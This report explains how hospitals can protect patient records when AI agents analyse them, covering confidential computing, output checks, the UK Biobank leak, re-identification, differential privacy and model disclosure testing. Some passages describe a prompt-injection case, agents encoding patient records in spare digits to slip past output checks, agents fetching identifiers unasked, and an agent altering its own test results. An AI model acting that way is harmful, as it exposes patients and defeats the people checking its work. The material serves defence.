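The slowdown is small if the software is set up well. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared models running on the same B200 machine with the protection on and off. Well-configured models lost about 1% to 3% of their speed, but standard serving software could lose 30% to 40%. Training on eight GPUs was 10% to 13% slower.

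Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which develops tools for this technology, but university researchers have reported similar figures. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) measured a loss of 4% to 8% on the older H100. The loss shrank when the GPU handled longer inputs or more requests at once, and *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same pattern on the H200. An agent working for one analyst sends few requests at once, so it would probably slow down more than a busy shared service.

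Omega's figures cover a whole agent, including its tools and communication. Each step took on average 7% longer than in ordinary virtual machines and 36% longer than in containers. Attesting the platform, the model and the agent together took about 25 seconds, and Omega can reuse most of that work. The prototype tested lacked one of the design's layers of internal isolation, but Bodea and colleagues estimate that the missing layer would add very little time.

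### What the hardware does not stop

Confidential computing keeps the cloud operator from reading the data, but it doesn't control what the agent does with data the agent is allowed to read. Neither confidential computing nor a microVM would stop the agent from sending the patient file over an open connection.

Bodea and colleagues therefore added a policy engine to Omega, which checks every message to a tool or another agent before it leaves. The engine runs outside the agent's memory, so the agent can't switch it off. Its rules can restrict the destination, the function, the contents and the number of calls, or require the user's approval. In one example, a shopping agent reads a hidden instruction to always buy guitars in pairs, and a rule that allows only one purchase blocks the second. For the hospital, a rule could permit only queries to the readmissions view. The rules can't catch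 every misuse of a permitted action. For example, the agent could put the wrong patient's details in a report that it is allowed to write.

Good rules are especially important with an open-weight model, because it may be more likely to misuse its access. In Lee, Banerjee and Lee's experiment, for example, GPT-OSS-120b unnecessarily fetched patients' identifiers far more often than GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8 did.

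A model in protected memory can also reveal data in its answers. This matters if the hospital lets outsiders question a model about records they are not allowed to see. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) tested three small open-weight models running inside protected hardware. In a question-answering task, queries designed to extract sensitive details succeeded in 57% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

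Duddu and He's design, the trusted model environment, adds three defences: training the model to resist such queries, checking each answer with a second model, and rewriting any answer that fails the check. With all three in place, the models repeated sensitive details word for word in about 1% of cases. The check added 8.6 seconds to answers that had taken 2 to 3 seconds, and rewriting took another 29.4 seconds. By comparison, attestation added less than 0.2% to the running time, after about a minute of fingerprinting the model at the start.

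These results may not carry over to patient records. Duddu and He used public texts and marked the sensitive details in advance, which would be difficult with ward comments. They also used the same type of model to check the answers and to judge whether paraphrased details had leaked, so both steps could have missed the same leaks.

Researchers also continue to find attacks on the hardware itself. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes one that lets an attacker forge attestation reports on a generation of AMD server processors. Bodea and colleagues exclude physical attacks and side channels from the threats Omega is meant to withstand. A hospital should therefore still choose a cloud operator it has reason to trust.

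### Capability, computing and upkeep

The best open-weight models are now a few months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the lag on 3 December at 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. The true gap may be larger, because developers can tune their models to public tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones.

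These figures apply to the largest open-weight models, which most researchers can't run. In a guest post for DARE UK, a British programme for research with sensitive data, Nixon and colleagues point out that models such as Kimi-K3 need extremely powerful and expensive computers. A group with a single graphics card has to use models closer to those in RRBench.

Open-weight models are often cheaper to use than closed ones. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best one in September scored three points below the leading closed model on a general index and cost 60% as much. But that comparison doesn't include the cost of a hospital's own server, which is about the same whether or not anyone uses it. In the busiest hour of the Bonn pilot, the eight GPUs handled 40 requests, never more than two at once.

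A local model also needs continuous upkeep. *Beyond Pre-Training* (Conciatore, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes the difficulties at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The centre's usual scheduler runs jobs that finish, but a model service has to stay available, and workarounds that keep restarting the service break easily. The centre set aside about a dozen of its more than 2,500 nodes for a separate system, but still has to keep expensive processors from sitting idle when demand is low.

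A hospital has to update the serving software, test the network isolation after each update, and replace the model from time to time. A model that was 93 days behind when installed would be about 15 months behind after a year. If the hospital rents confidential machines, it doesn't have to maintain the hardware, but it does have to inspect the software and record new fingerprints whenever the software changes. Researchers who work in someone else's secure environment may be unable to bring in a model, since some environments, such as the UK Longitudinal Linkage Collaboration, forbid it.

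The readmissions task doesn't need the most capable model. A hospital with two H100s could run gpt-oss-120b, as the NHS study did. A hospital with one high-end graphics card could use a model like Gemma 4 31B, as long as the analyst writes detailed instructions and checks the code. A hospital without the staff to maintain either setup would probably protect its patients better by sending only column names and invented rows to a hosted model than by running a neglected server.

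## Secure research environments and the checking of results

The analyst will eventually want to take something out of the readmissions sandbox, such as a table for a paper or a chart for the hospital's board. Closing the network doesn't ensure that those files are safe to release. Statistics offices and health researchers faced this problem long before AI agents existed and developed secure research environments, where the data stays in place and staff review every file before it leaves. Genomics England calls its environment for genetic data "a reading library rather than a lending library" in *Importing and exporting files using the Airlock*.

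### From application to release

Suppose the readmissions data were in such an environment. The analyst would first apply for access as an individual, usually by completing data protection training, and their employer would sign a contract. A committee would then decide whether the project had a proper purpose and which data it needed. Staff would prepare a copy with only the necessary columns, leaving out names and hospital numbers.

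The analyst would work on that copy in a locked workspace, typically through a remote desktop. Code can run on the data there, but it can't reach the open internet, and the analyst can't copy files to another computer. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) recommends the same arrangement for hazardous biological data and lists two-factor login, strict controls on what enters and leaves, and independent output checks among its usual features.

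To take a result out, the analyst submits the file with an explanation of its contents, and someone else reviews it in what is called an output check or airlock. Our Future Health, a large British health study, requires a qualified member of staff to approve every export (*The 5 principles that keep our volunteers’ data safe*). Genomics England asks researchers to request only final results, ideally summaries, and the smallest amount of data their research requires (*What you can and can't export*). Its staff reject any request they judge would put participants at risk of re-identification.

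Some of the protection still depends on how researchers behave, because no workspace can stop someone from photographing the screen. Genomics England forbids its users to share logins or take screenshots, and it can ban a whole institution for a deliberate breach.

### The Five Safes

Many of these environments organise their controls under the Five Safes, a framework that Britain's Office for National Statistics developed in 2003. The definitions below are based on *How to strengthen health data research following the UK Biobank incident* (Jefferson and Smith, 2026).

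| Part | What it requires | What an ordinary agent sandbox provides |
|---|---|---|
| Safe people | Only trained, accredited researchers get access | Nothing |
| Safe projects | The use is appropriate and ethical, and benefits the public | Nothing |
| Safe data | The data includes no more than the project needs, and no direct identifiers | Nothing by itself, though a narrow database role can help |
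| Safe settings | Researchers use the data in a secure, controlled environment | Most of this, if the network is closed |
| Safe outputs | Someone checks results before release | Nothing |

A sandbox therefore covers one of the five. The hospital partly covered a second by giving the readmissions agent a view with masked columns, but it has no procedure for the other three.

Agents also make the "safe people" principle harder to apply. Training and contracts work partly because a researcher who breaks the rules can lose access or a job, but that threat doesn't deter a language model. The person who starts the agent must be accountable for what it does, and the environment's logs should show whether the person or the agent ran each command.

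### The rules that output checkers apply

Checkers use methods from a field called statistical disclosure control. The exact numbers differ between environments, so those below are examples.

The most familiar rule is a minimum count. With a minimum of ten, the analyst can't release a table showing that four patients over 90 returned to hospital after a hip operation, because someone who recognised one of them could learn something new about that person. Hiding that count isn't enough if the row also shows a total of 45 and only one other count, 41, because any reader can subtract to find the missing number. The checker then has to hide a second figure or merge some categories.

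A dominance rule covers totals and averages, where one very large value can expose a person even if the group meets the minimum size. Suppose 12 patients on a ward spent 400 days in hospital between them, and one of them stayed for 340. The group passes a minimum count of ten, but anyone who guesses that the other 11 stayed about five days each can estimate the long stay at 345 days. A checker might reject any total if one person accounts for more than half of it.

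Some environments round every count, for example to the nearest five. This makes exact calculations harder because a small difference between two tables disappears or becomes uncertain. Rounding has little effect on the analysis when the counts are in the thousands, but it can spoil a study of a rare disease.

Checkers also look for individual records in outputs that look like summaries. For example, each dot on a scatter plot may represent one patient, whereas a regression coefficient calculated from 50,000 hospital stays is usually safe to release.

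### Two tables that pass and one patient they reveal

The hardest cases involve files that are harmless on their own. Suppose the analyst asks for the number of heart failure patients on one ward who came back within 30 days. A colleague then suggests leaving out patients on dialysis, and the analyst has the agent run the table again.

| Patients | Readmitted | Not readmitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
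| All with heart failure | 16 | 35 | 51 |
| The same group without dialysis patients | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| **First row minus second** | **1** | **0** | **1** |

Every count in the two tables is above ten, so each table passes. Subtracting one table from the other shows that the group included exactly one dialysis patient, who was readmitted. A neighbour who knows that a man on that ward had heart failure and was on dialysis can work out that he was back in hospital within a month. If the tables also listed the reason for each readmission, the neighbour could learn that too.

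Rounding to the nearest five would prevent this disclosure, because 16 and 15 both become 15, and 51 and 50 both become 50. It wouldn't help if the tables also gave exact averages, as in the earlier example where two averages revealed a patient's age. A more general remedy is to compare each new request with everything the project has already released. To do this, the checker needs a record of past releases and a clear description of which patients each table covers.

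### The UK Biobank incident

UK Biobank, which holds health and genetic data on about 500,000 volunteers, had a locked workspace but no check on outputs. In April 2026 it discovered that people were offering some of this data for sale, though no AI agent was involved.

The June report by UK Biobank's Oversight Committee (2026) explains how the gap arose. From 2012, approved researchers downloaded pseudonymised data to their own computers. UK Biobank opened a cloud platform in 2021, and from mid-2024 it required almost all researchers to work there. It marked the files it supplied as non-downloadable, but researchers could still download their own results, which journals require for publication. UK Biobank prohibited them from putting participants' records into results files and trained them on this policy, but nobody checked whether they complied.

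On 14 April an anonymous researcher emailed UK Biobank about an offer on Xianyu, a consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff went through more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered help with analysis, or statistics that anyone could download for free, but three appeared to offer participants' records.

One listing described records of all 500,000 participants, including diagnosis codes. UK Biobank traced the data to a project at the Second Xiangya Hospital. The lead researcher there said a postgraduate who wasn't registered on the project had used a colleague's login to export it. Another listing led to Tongji Hospital, where a temporary employee had entered the platform through a registered researcher's account.

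In the remaining case, a screenshot in the listing matched data supplied to Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, which was working with the China-Japan Union Hospital. But the dataset that the Beijing hospital obtained from the seller had been supplied to a different project, at Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital. The Committee had no explanation for the mismatch when it reported.

UK Biobank believes that in all three cases the people involved modified the tabular data and then exported it from the platform, and that nobody bought any of it. Both conclusions are uncertain because the Committee relied heavily on what the institutions told it and had little chance to verify their accounts. UK Biobank has since begun to review the platform's access logs back to mid-2024, but the logs may be incomplete.

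At the British government's request, UK Biobank closed the platform to every researcher. It also banned the institutions it had linked to the listings.

A year earlier, medConfidential (2025), a British campaign group for medical privacy, had quoted a letter about this weakness, in which some users of the platform (RAP) warned that a malicious user "could trivially export data from RAP in several different ways". In March 2026, medConfidential's *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) described the platform as "seemingly without output checking". UK Biobank was already planning an automated check. In 2025 it had agreed with the government and NHS England to keep family doctors' records off the platform until a check was working, but it had not applied the same condition to the hospital diagnoses and other data already there.

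### What isolation missed

The data left UK Biobank's platform by the platform's own route for exporting results, so nobody had to break out. This was possible because a modified copy of a protected file counted as a new file that the researcher had made.

An agent could do the same thing with no bad intent. After fitting the readmissions model, it will probably save a file of predictions, with one row for each stay giving the patient's project number, a risk score and whether the patient came back. The agent created this file, and it looks like a result, but it describes 50,000 individual stays. On a platform with UK Biobank's old rules, the analyst could have downloaded it without anyone noticing.

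The Committee expects that such an incident "should no longer be possible" once an output check is running, which seems too confident. A check should catch a plain table of records, but it won't stop people from borrowing accounts, and it may miss disguised data. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, uses the incident to argue that approving researchers in advance is not enough, and that oversight should continue after they have access, with institutions accountable for where the data goes. This applies at least as much to agents, because a committee approves a project once, while the agent decides what to do with the data at every step.

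### UK Biobank since June

UK Biobank says it will carry out all nine of the Committee's recommendations. These include an output check (manual at first, then automated), controls on what researchers bring onto the platform, and the deletion of data that researchers downloaded in earlier years.

In June the Committee said the platform would stay closed until an output check was in place. UK Biobank's chief executive later announced that researchers would return before then, in stages from September, but would at first be unable to download any results (Collins, 2026, *UKB-RAP*). A manual check with limited capacity would follow later in the year, and an automated one by early 2027. Blocking all downloads also prevents unchecked results from leaving the platform, but it means researchers can analyse the data without being able to take out the figures they need for a paper.

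The reopening planned for September was delayed. According to UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?*, access depended on outside experts confirming that the platform was secure, approval from the public bodies that supply health records, and each institution meeting its own obligations. Cui (2026), writing for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, reported on 13 November that an independent security company had cleared the platform, but UK Biobank was still waiting for approval from the government and the health data bodies. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invites researchers to a session on 16 December about the staged reopening, so access has probably begun to return or will soon.

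### More files to check and more places to hide data

DARE UK points out that developers are already building agents into VS Code and RStudio, two widely used programs for coding and statistics. In a secure environment without internet access, these features work only if a model runs inside the environment, as in the NHS medication study. Many environments lack the computing power for this. *Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing and Data Services* (2026) describes FRIDGE, a project that would let an environment send work to an isolated part of the Isambard-AI supercomputer and collect the results, while the environment's operator keeps control of the data and users.

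An analyst working by hand might request 20 tables over a whole project, but an agent inside the environment could produce 200 in an afternoon. The work of comparing them grows faster than the number of tables, because any pair might isolate a patient as the dialysis tables did. There are 190 pairs among 20 tables and 19,900 among 200.

The hospital can reduce the work of checking results by letting the agent make any number of tables inside the environment and having the analyst choose the few that should leave. It also helps if the analyst decides which patients to include before the analysis starts. Deciding then whether to include dialysis patients, for example, avoids the need for a second table.

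Disguised data is harder to deal with. An agent manipulated by a prompt injection or working for a dishonest user could encode records in a file that looks like an ordinary result. Statistical software often prints numbers with 15 digits when the reader needs only three, and the 12 spare digits can hold about 5 bytes. If a shortened patient record takes 100 bytes, 20 such numbers could hold one record, and a table of 1,000 could hold 50. A checker who looked only for small counts would find nothing wrong with the table.

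Rounding every number to three digits removes extra digits that could hide data and that readers wouldn't use. For the same reason, the hospital should release results only in plain formats and redraw each chart from a checked table instead of releasing the agent's image file. An agent could still convey information by choosing which results to report or in what order, but these measures leave room for very little data.

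A trained model can hold far more data than other research results. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026) describes models as too large to inspect. Some environments don't let them leave at all. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) argues that researchers can test a model inside the environment and take out only what they have learned from it.

Files that the analyst imports also need to be checked. A document could contain a prompt injection, and a script could disguise sensitive data to get it past the output check. UK Biobank is adding controls on uploads from untrusted sources alongside its output check.

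### Automated output checks

Most British secure research environments still check outputs by hand, according to a DARE UK survey that Jefferson and Smith cite. *SACRO*, a British project on semi-automated checking, calls output checking a major bottleneck in research on confidential data. In a semi-automated system, software applies the fixed rules and flags doubtful files, and a person makes the decision. The project worked with the public and other interested groups to develop principles for such systems, which are set out in its *Consensus Statement on the use of Automation* (2023).

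DARE UK then ran six projects over 13 months from February 2025, in which more than ten working research environments tested new tools, including some for output checking. These trials are evidence that the tools can fit into an environment's daily work. But before relying on a tool, a hospital also needs to know how often it lets unsafe files through.

The hospital can measure the tool's error rates itself. Staff could prepare 100 sets of results from synthetic patients and build a known fault into 30 of them, such as a small count, a dominant value, a pair of tables that differ by one person, or a file of predictions labelled as something harmless. They would then count how many of the 30 faulty sets the tool misses and how many of the other 70 it wrongly blocks.

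Software should do best at checking the rules that are pure arithmetic. It can compare 19,900 pairs of tables in moments, which no person would attempt, provided it has a record of which patients each table covers. That record will be more reliable if the software runs inside the environment while the agent creates the table than if it receives only the finished file. Disguised data will probably remain the weak point, since an automated check for small counts would miss it, as would a person who looks only for small counts. Using a language model as the only checker would also be risky, because of prompt injection.

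UK Biobank's automated check will be a demanding test of the approach because tens of thousands of scientists use its data. UK Biobank has given that scale as one reason it had no check before.

### European and British rules

In the European Union, checking outputs is becoming a legal duty. The European Health Data Space, a regulation adopted in 2025, will let researchers apply to use health records from any member state, but they will have to analyse them in a "secure processing environment". Article 73 sets the main requirements:

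- Only people named in the data permit may enter, each with their own user identity, and they may see only the data that the permit covers.
- The operator must protect the data against unauthorised reading, copying, changes and removal.
- The operator must log who used the environment and what they did, and keep the access logs for at least a year.
- Users may download only non-personal data, such as anonymous statistics.
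- The environment must undergo regular audits.

Most of the adopted rules on research use apply from March 2029, and the European Commission has until March 2027 to set the technical details. Lifebit, a company that sells software for these environments, concludes that every national body granting access will need to check outputs on a national scale. Lifebit would profit from that, but operators seem to have no other way to ensure that only non-personal data leaves the environment.

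Because the regulation's permits name people, an agent would presumably work under the identity of a researcher on the permit, who would be responsible for its actions. The requirement for individual identities is also directly relevant to the UK Biobank case, where people used borrowed logins despite a rule against sharing them.

Britain relies more on guidance. UK government policy for NHS data is to move from sharing copies to giving access inside secure data environments, the NHS's name for secure research environments. On 2 July 2026 the government published *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) for holders of genetic data that receive government funding. According to the Health Research Authority's *Our response to new guidance on safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), the government expects them to use secure data environments, control access from abroad and adopt security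 measures based on the Five Safes. UK Biobank's Oversight Committee said in June that the health department would soon issue further guidelines for secure data environments, which UK Biobank's platform will have to meet.

DARE UK has also developed a technical standard, SATRE, which sets out principles, requirements and recommendations for building these environments. But Jefferson and Smith say that Britain has around 100 such environments and no mandatory standards, so each institution decides how strict to be. Scotland accredits its own environments for health data, and the UK Statistics Authority accredits environments for other kinds of data. Jefferson and Smith want independent accreditation for all environments. Jefferson directs DARE UK, so she has a stake in SATRE, but the UK Biobank case supports the argument, since contracts and training had not kept the data on the platform.

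Until accreditation is compulsory, a hospital that puts its records into someone else's environment should ask who checks the outputs, which rules they apply and whether they compare each request with earlier releases. A hospital that uses its own sandbox can appoint a staff member from outside the project to check the outputs in the same way, and give that person the only account that can copy files out.

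## What de-identified data, synthetic data and trained models still reveal

A hospital can strip the identifiers from its records, replace the records with invented ones, or keep them where they are and let only a trained model leave. Each option lowers the risk but can still reveal something about real patients. This limits the common advice to put only harmless data in the sandbox so that a leak would matter little.

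### How ordinary facts single out a patient

Under HIPAA's Safe Harbor method, a hospital can treat records as de-identified once it has removed 18 types of identifier, including names, record numbers and exact dates. It must put everyone over 89 into one age group. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining facts could identify someone, but the method includes no way to measure whether they could.

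Facts that many people share can be unique in combination. In a well-known estimate from the 1990 US census, 87% of Americans had a unique combination of ZIP code, sex and date of birth. A later analysis of the same census put the figure at 61%. Statisticians measure this risk with k-anonymity, where k is the number of records that share the same combination of facts, so a k of 1 means that only one record matches.

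The masked readmissions view described earlier has no names or dates, but it might have 10 age bands, 7 discharge weekdays, 15 common lengths of stay and 50 diagnosis groups. That makes 52,500 possible combinations for 50,000 stays. Patients with common conditions will often share a combination, but many with rarer conditions will be the only one in theirs. The random patient number makes re-identification easier because it links a patient's stays. Someone who knows how long a neighbour spent in hospital on two occasions can search for a patient with both lengths of stay.

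In *K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations*, Weatherhead, Hasan and colleagues (2026) simulated how quickly the number of matching patients falls as more facts about a patient are revealed. They took 5,000 patients from a synthetic database of 133,262 and revealed up to 11 facts about each, in the order a doctor might present a case. A typical patient had about 13,700 matches after the first fact, the decade of their age, and fewer than five after seven facts. By the end, 79.9% of the patients had fewer than five matches and 64.6% were unique. When the rarest facts came first, four were typically enough to leave fewer than five matches.

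To identify a patient whose record is unique in a database, an attacker also needs a source that connects the same facts to a name. A patient who is unique among 133,262 people may share those facts with several others in the whole country. Within a hospital's own area, though, a neighbour may remember enough to identify the patient.

Free text is harder to make safe. In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that Safe Harbor was designed for tables and ignores the clues to identity in clinical notes. "Lives alone above the bakery" contains none of the usual identifiers but could still identify a patient. Software doesn't reliably find even the names. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a trained model that found only 39% of the names in a collection of nursing notes, while dictionary-based tools found 97%. A hospital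 that wants to keep the ward comments should have staff mark the names in a few hundred of them and count how many its software misses.

### Whether language models make this easier

In 2008, two researchers showed they could match "anonymous" Netflix users to people whose film ratings they partly knew, using a method designed for the data. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, tested whether AI agents could do the same from plain instructions. Each agent received the rating histories of 1,000 users and a few films that one of them had rated. The researchers had changed half the ratings by a star and shifted the dates by up to three weeks.

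| Films the agent knew about | Classical method | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56.0–60.2% | 79.2% | 53.3% |
| 4 | 90.5–91.8% | 94.8% | 97.3% |
| 8 | 98.3–98.8% | 99.0% | 97.3% |

GPT-5 clearly outperformed the classical method only when it had two films to work from, and Claude 4.5 did no better than the classical method in that case. The larger change is that the attack no longer requires a specialist. The agents worked in a sandbox without web access, so a closed network doesn't prevent this kind of matching if both files are inside it.

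Agents sometimes link records without being asked. Ko and colleagues gave them pairs of tables, one with identities and one without, with exactly one person in common. They asked an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 identified the shared person in 77% of cases, o4-mini in 40% and GPT-5 in 13%. An instruction to protect privacy cut these rates to 7%, 5% and 0%, but also lowered the agents' scores on the actual task by 5 to 10 percentage points. Each table had only ten rows, so the rates would be different for a file of 50,000 stays. The hospital should still keep any file with names, such as an appointment list, out of the readmissions sandbox.

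Agents with web search can re-identify people from text alone. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 interviews about work from public information about real people and removed the direct identifiers. The five best setups named the right person in 47% to 48% of the interviews. Three open-weight models did so in 15% to 28% without searching, using what they had learned in training. A hospital that runs a local model therefore brings some outside knowledge into its closed environment.

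Wen and Li took a sample of interviews that agents could identify and masked the remaining names of people, places and organisations. For 85.3% of these interviews, at least one agent still succeeded. A privacy instruction worked better than the extra masking, cutting average accuracy on the sample from 75.1% to 21.6%. But in 37% of the answers that withheld the name, the agent had already retrieved it. The medical agents in an earlier experiment similarly fetched identifiers that never appeared in their answers.

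These were unusually easy targets because they had all publicised themselves on Reddit and linked to their own web pages. Most patients leave less to find online, and none of these tests used real hospital records. But re-identification now takes much less effort to attempt. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that extracts clues from two collections of pseudonymous text, searches for likely matches between them and checks the best candidates. An attacker can run such a system on everyone in a dataset, whereas a human investigator would have to pick a few people. A hospital should therefore protect de-identified patient records almost as carefully as the originals.

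### Invented patients

There are two main ways to make synthetic data. Some generators, such as Synthea, build patients from medical rules and population statistics. Others learn from real records. For example, one public dataset of emergency visits came from a statistical model of de-identified English NHS records from 2014 to 2018.

A simple generator of the second type could produce a readmissions file one column at a time. It would first draw an age band in the proportions found in the real file, then a diagnosis from those common at that age, then a length of stay from those seen with that age and diagnosis. Finally, it would draw whether the patient was readmitted, using the readmission rate for similar patients.

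Synthetic data can copy real people. If a hospital had only one patient over 90 with a certain rare diagnosis, and that patient stayed for 43 days, the generator has no other length of stay to draw from, so every invented patient over 90 with that diagnosis will also stay for 43 days. More flexible generators, such as neural networks, can memorise entire rows. The hospital can reduce the risk by merging rare groups before it fits the generator. It should also search the output for rows that match real ones, although a search for exact copies will miss near copies.

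Synthetic data can also give wrong answers. In the simple generator above, the weekday of discharge has no effect on who is readmitted, so an analyst studying its output would conclude that patients sent home on a Friday do no worse than others, even if the real records show that they do. According to a validation study that Weatherhead and colleagues cite, Synthea, a rule-based generator, is reliable on demographics and on which services patients receive, but weaker on what happens to them afterwards. Readmission is one of those later outcomes. Making a generator more faithful would fix some of these errors, but would usually bring it closer to copying the real patients.

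**Synthetic data is best used for writing and testing code before a single run on the real data.** Its statistics hardly matter for this, so the hospital can make up a file from the column descriptions, without using any real records, and add typical faults such as missing ages, duplicate stays and discharges dated before admission. A hosted agent then writes the readmissions script in an ordinary sandbox. The analyst reads the script and runs it on the real file in a closed sandbox, with no agent present.

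This way, the model's provider never receives a patient's row, so the hospital can use any model it likes. However, real records contain faults that the made-up data doesn't include, and these can make the script fail. When that happens, the analyst should describe the problem to the agent in general terms, because a pasted error message may quote a patient's data. Several rounds of this are tedious, but for a standard analysis like the readmissions model, this approach is probably the best compromise between privacy and convenience.

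### Differential privacy and the query budget

Some analyses need answers from the real records. Differential privacy limits what those answers can reveal about any one person by adding random noise to them. A method M is differentially private if it satisfies this condition:

**Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ**

Here D and D′ are any two versions of the dataset that differ only in one patient's records, and S is any set of possible answers. The condition requires an answer to be nearly as likely without the patient as with them. Someone who sees the answer therefore can't learn much from it about whether the patient was in the data, whatever else they already know.

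ε (epsilon) limits how much the probabilities may differ. Including a patient can make any answer at most about 1.11 times as likely when ε = 0.1, and about 2.7 times as likely when ε = 1. δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases that break this limit. It has to be far below one divided by the number of patients, because a method that published each patient's full record with probability δ would also satisfy the condition. With 50,000 patients and a δ of 1 in 50,000, such a method would publish one record on average.

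For a count that each patient can change by at most one, the standard method adds noise with an average size of 1/ε. At ε = 0.1, the answer is typically off by about ten patients, which matters little in a count of 6,000 readmissions but makes a count of 16 useless. The noise also hides the dialysis patient from the earlier example, because nobody could reliably tell a noisy 16 from a noisy 15. A patient with several stays can change a count of stays by more than one, so the hospital should count patients instead or add more noise.

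Noise protects less with every answer. If the agent could ask for the same count 100 times, it could average the answers and remove most of the noise. The hospital therefore sets a total budget for ε, and each query uses part of it. If the ε values are simply added, a total of 1 allows ten queries at ε = 0.1, and an agent that makes 200 such queries uses 20. The factor of 2.7 then becomes e^20, or about 485 million, which is no meaningful protection.

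Advanced composition, a standard and tighter way to add up the privacy loss, gives a total loss of about 9.5 instead of 20 for the same 200 queries, if the hospital accepts an extra δ of one in a million. This is still far over the budget, and for only ten queries simple addition gives the lower total. Advanced composition helps more if the hospital plans for 200 queries from the start. To keep the total within 1, the hospital would need average noise of about 77 patients per count, compared with 200 under simple addition.

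It is better to make fewer queries. If each patient belongs to only one age band, a complete table of patients by age band uses no more of the privacy budget than a single count, because each patient affects only one cell. Once the hospital has released a noisy table, the agent can reread it and calculate from it without using any more of the budget. The hospital could use its whole budget on ten well-chosen tables and give the agent only those.

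The privacy budget has to cover the whole dataset rather than each session, because two analysts could combine their answers. The software that answers the queries should track the budget out of the agent's reach and refuse further queries when it runs out. Differential privacy also protects groups less well than individuals. Preen and Smith (2025), in *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models*, point out that ε is multiplied by the size of the group, so a budget of 1 for one patient becomes 5 for a family of five.

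### How a trained model carries data out

Some types of trained model store patients' records by design. A nearest-neighbour model, for example, makes predictions by looking up the most similar patients in its training data, so anyone with the model file has those patients' data. *Practical guide to Artificial Intelligence risks and mitigations for Trusted Research Environments* (2025) recommends anonymising the data before training such a model, or keeping the model in place and letting trusted users send it queries.

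Other models store details about individuals by accident. A decision tree uses a series of yes-or-no questions to sort patients into small groups, called leaves, and bases its predictions on what happened to the patients in each leaf. By default, scikit-learn, the software in the hosted code interpreters described earlier, allows a leaf to contain just one patient. Suppose the tree separates out patients over 90 with a hip fracture who stayed for more than 40 days, and there is only one. That leaf records whether this patient returned to hospital. A logistic regression with 20 coefficients, fitted to 50,000 stays, can store very little of this detail.

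Even a model that reveals no complete record may allow membership inference, where an attacker works out whether a given person's record was in the training data. Models tend to make smaller errors on records they were trained on. In a widely used attack called LiRA, the attacker trains perhaps 50 to 100 comparison models without the person's record, then checks whether the real model does unusually well on that record compared with them. The attacker needs the model's predictions but not its parameters. Finding that someone is in the readmissions file reveals that they were in hospital, and finding them in a file from an HIV clinic would reveal a diagnosis.

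*Tab-MIA* (2025) reports that language models can also memorise tables well enough for effective membership inference (working out whether particular data was used in training). A hospital that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its patient records should therefore protect the resulting model as carefully as the records.

Preen and Smith measured the risk for tree-based models, using about 73,600 combinations of settings and datasets. The six datasets included intensive care and emergency records. Deep trees, many trees and small leaves carried the most risk. Simple rules learned from one dataset identified the riskiest fifth of settings on the others with an average accuracy of 91% to 95%, depending on the type of model. Avoiding those settings usually reduced the model's performance only slightly. In one case it lowered the attack's score by 0.13 and the model's own score by 0.005, on a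 scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An agent that tunes a model may try hundreds of settings for a slightly better score, so the hospital should exclude the risky ones before the agent starts.

The attacks were less precise than these scores might imply. When Preen and Smith allowed very few false alarms, LiRA clearly beat random guessing in only 451 combinations. But the difference between the records with the attack's highest and lowest confidence scores was almost always statistically significant. An attacker could therefore learn something about a few people, even if the attack fails for most.

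### Testing a model before release

SACRO-ML is open-source software that secure research environments can use to test models. It has one part for use during training and another for use afterwards (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022, *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments*).

The first part, SafeModel, wraps standard modelling software and warns researchers about risky settings, such as leaves with too few patients. The environment's staff set the limits in a file that researchers can't change. SafeModel also detects poor practice, such as changing a setting after training so that the model appears safer than it is.

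The second part runs attacks on the finished model, including LiRA and a "worst-case" attack that learns from the model's outputs on the actual training and test records. No outsider would have this information, but the worst-case test is still useful because staff can't know what attacks people will invent after the release. Another test removes one value from a patient's record and tries to recover it from the model. Suppose it recovers the diagnosis for 12% of patients in the training data and 4% of patients the model has never seen. The ratio of 3 shows that the model leaks information about its training patients, since general medical patterns would help equally with both groups. SACRO-ML puts the results in a report for the output checkers.

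If an agent trained the model, the checkers should run these attacks themselves, because an agent that can edit its own code could alter the tests or their results, by mistake or because of a prompt injection. Staff should also hold back some records from the start, so that they can test with patients the model has certainly never seen.

The VISTA toolkit makes these tests part of a longer review. According to DARE UK's *VISTA*, Cambridge University Hospitals led the 14-month project behind the toolkit, which aimed to prepare the East of England's secure data environment for AI. Reviewers use the toolkit when a researcher first applies, to find out what model the project will train, what data it needs and which safeguards it should have. The toolkit also includes a register of approved models. According to Eastern England Secure Data Environment's *Eastern England SDE Researcher Model Disclosure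 Control SOP* (2026), researchers document the model's purpose and training before release, and output checkers use the SACRO-ML results to decide whether to release the model, send it back for revision or refuse it.

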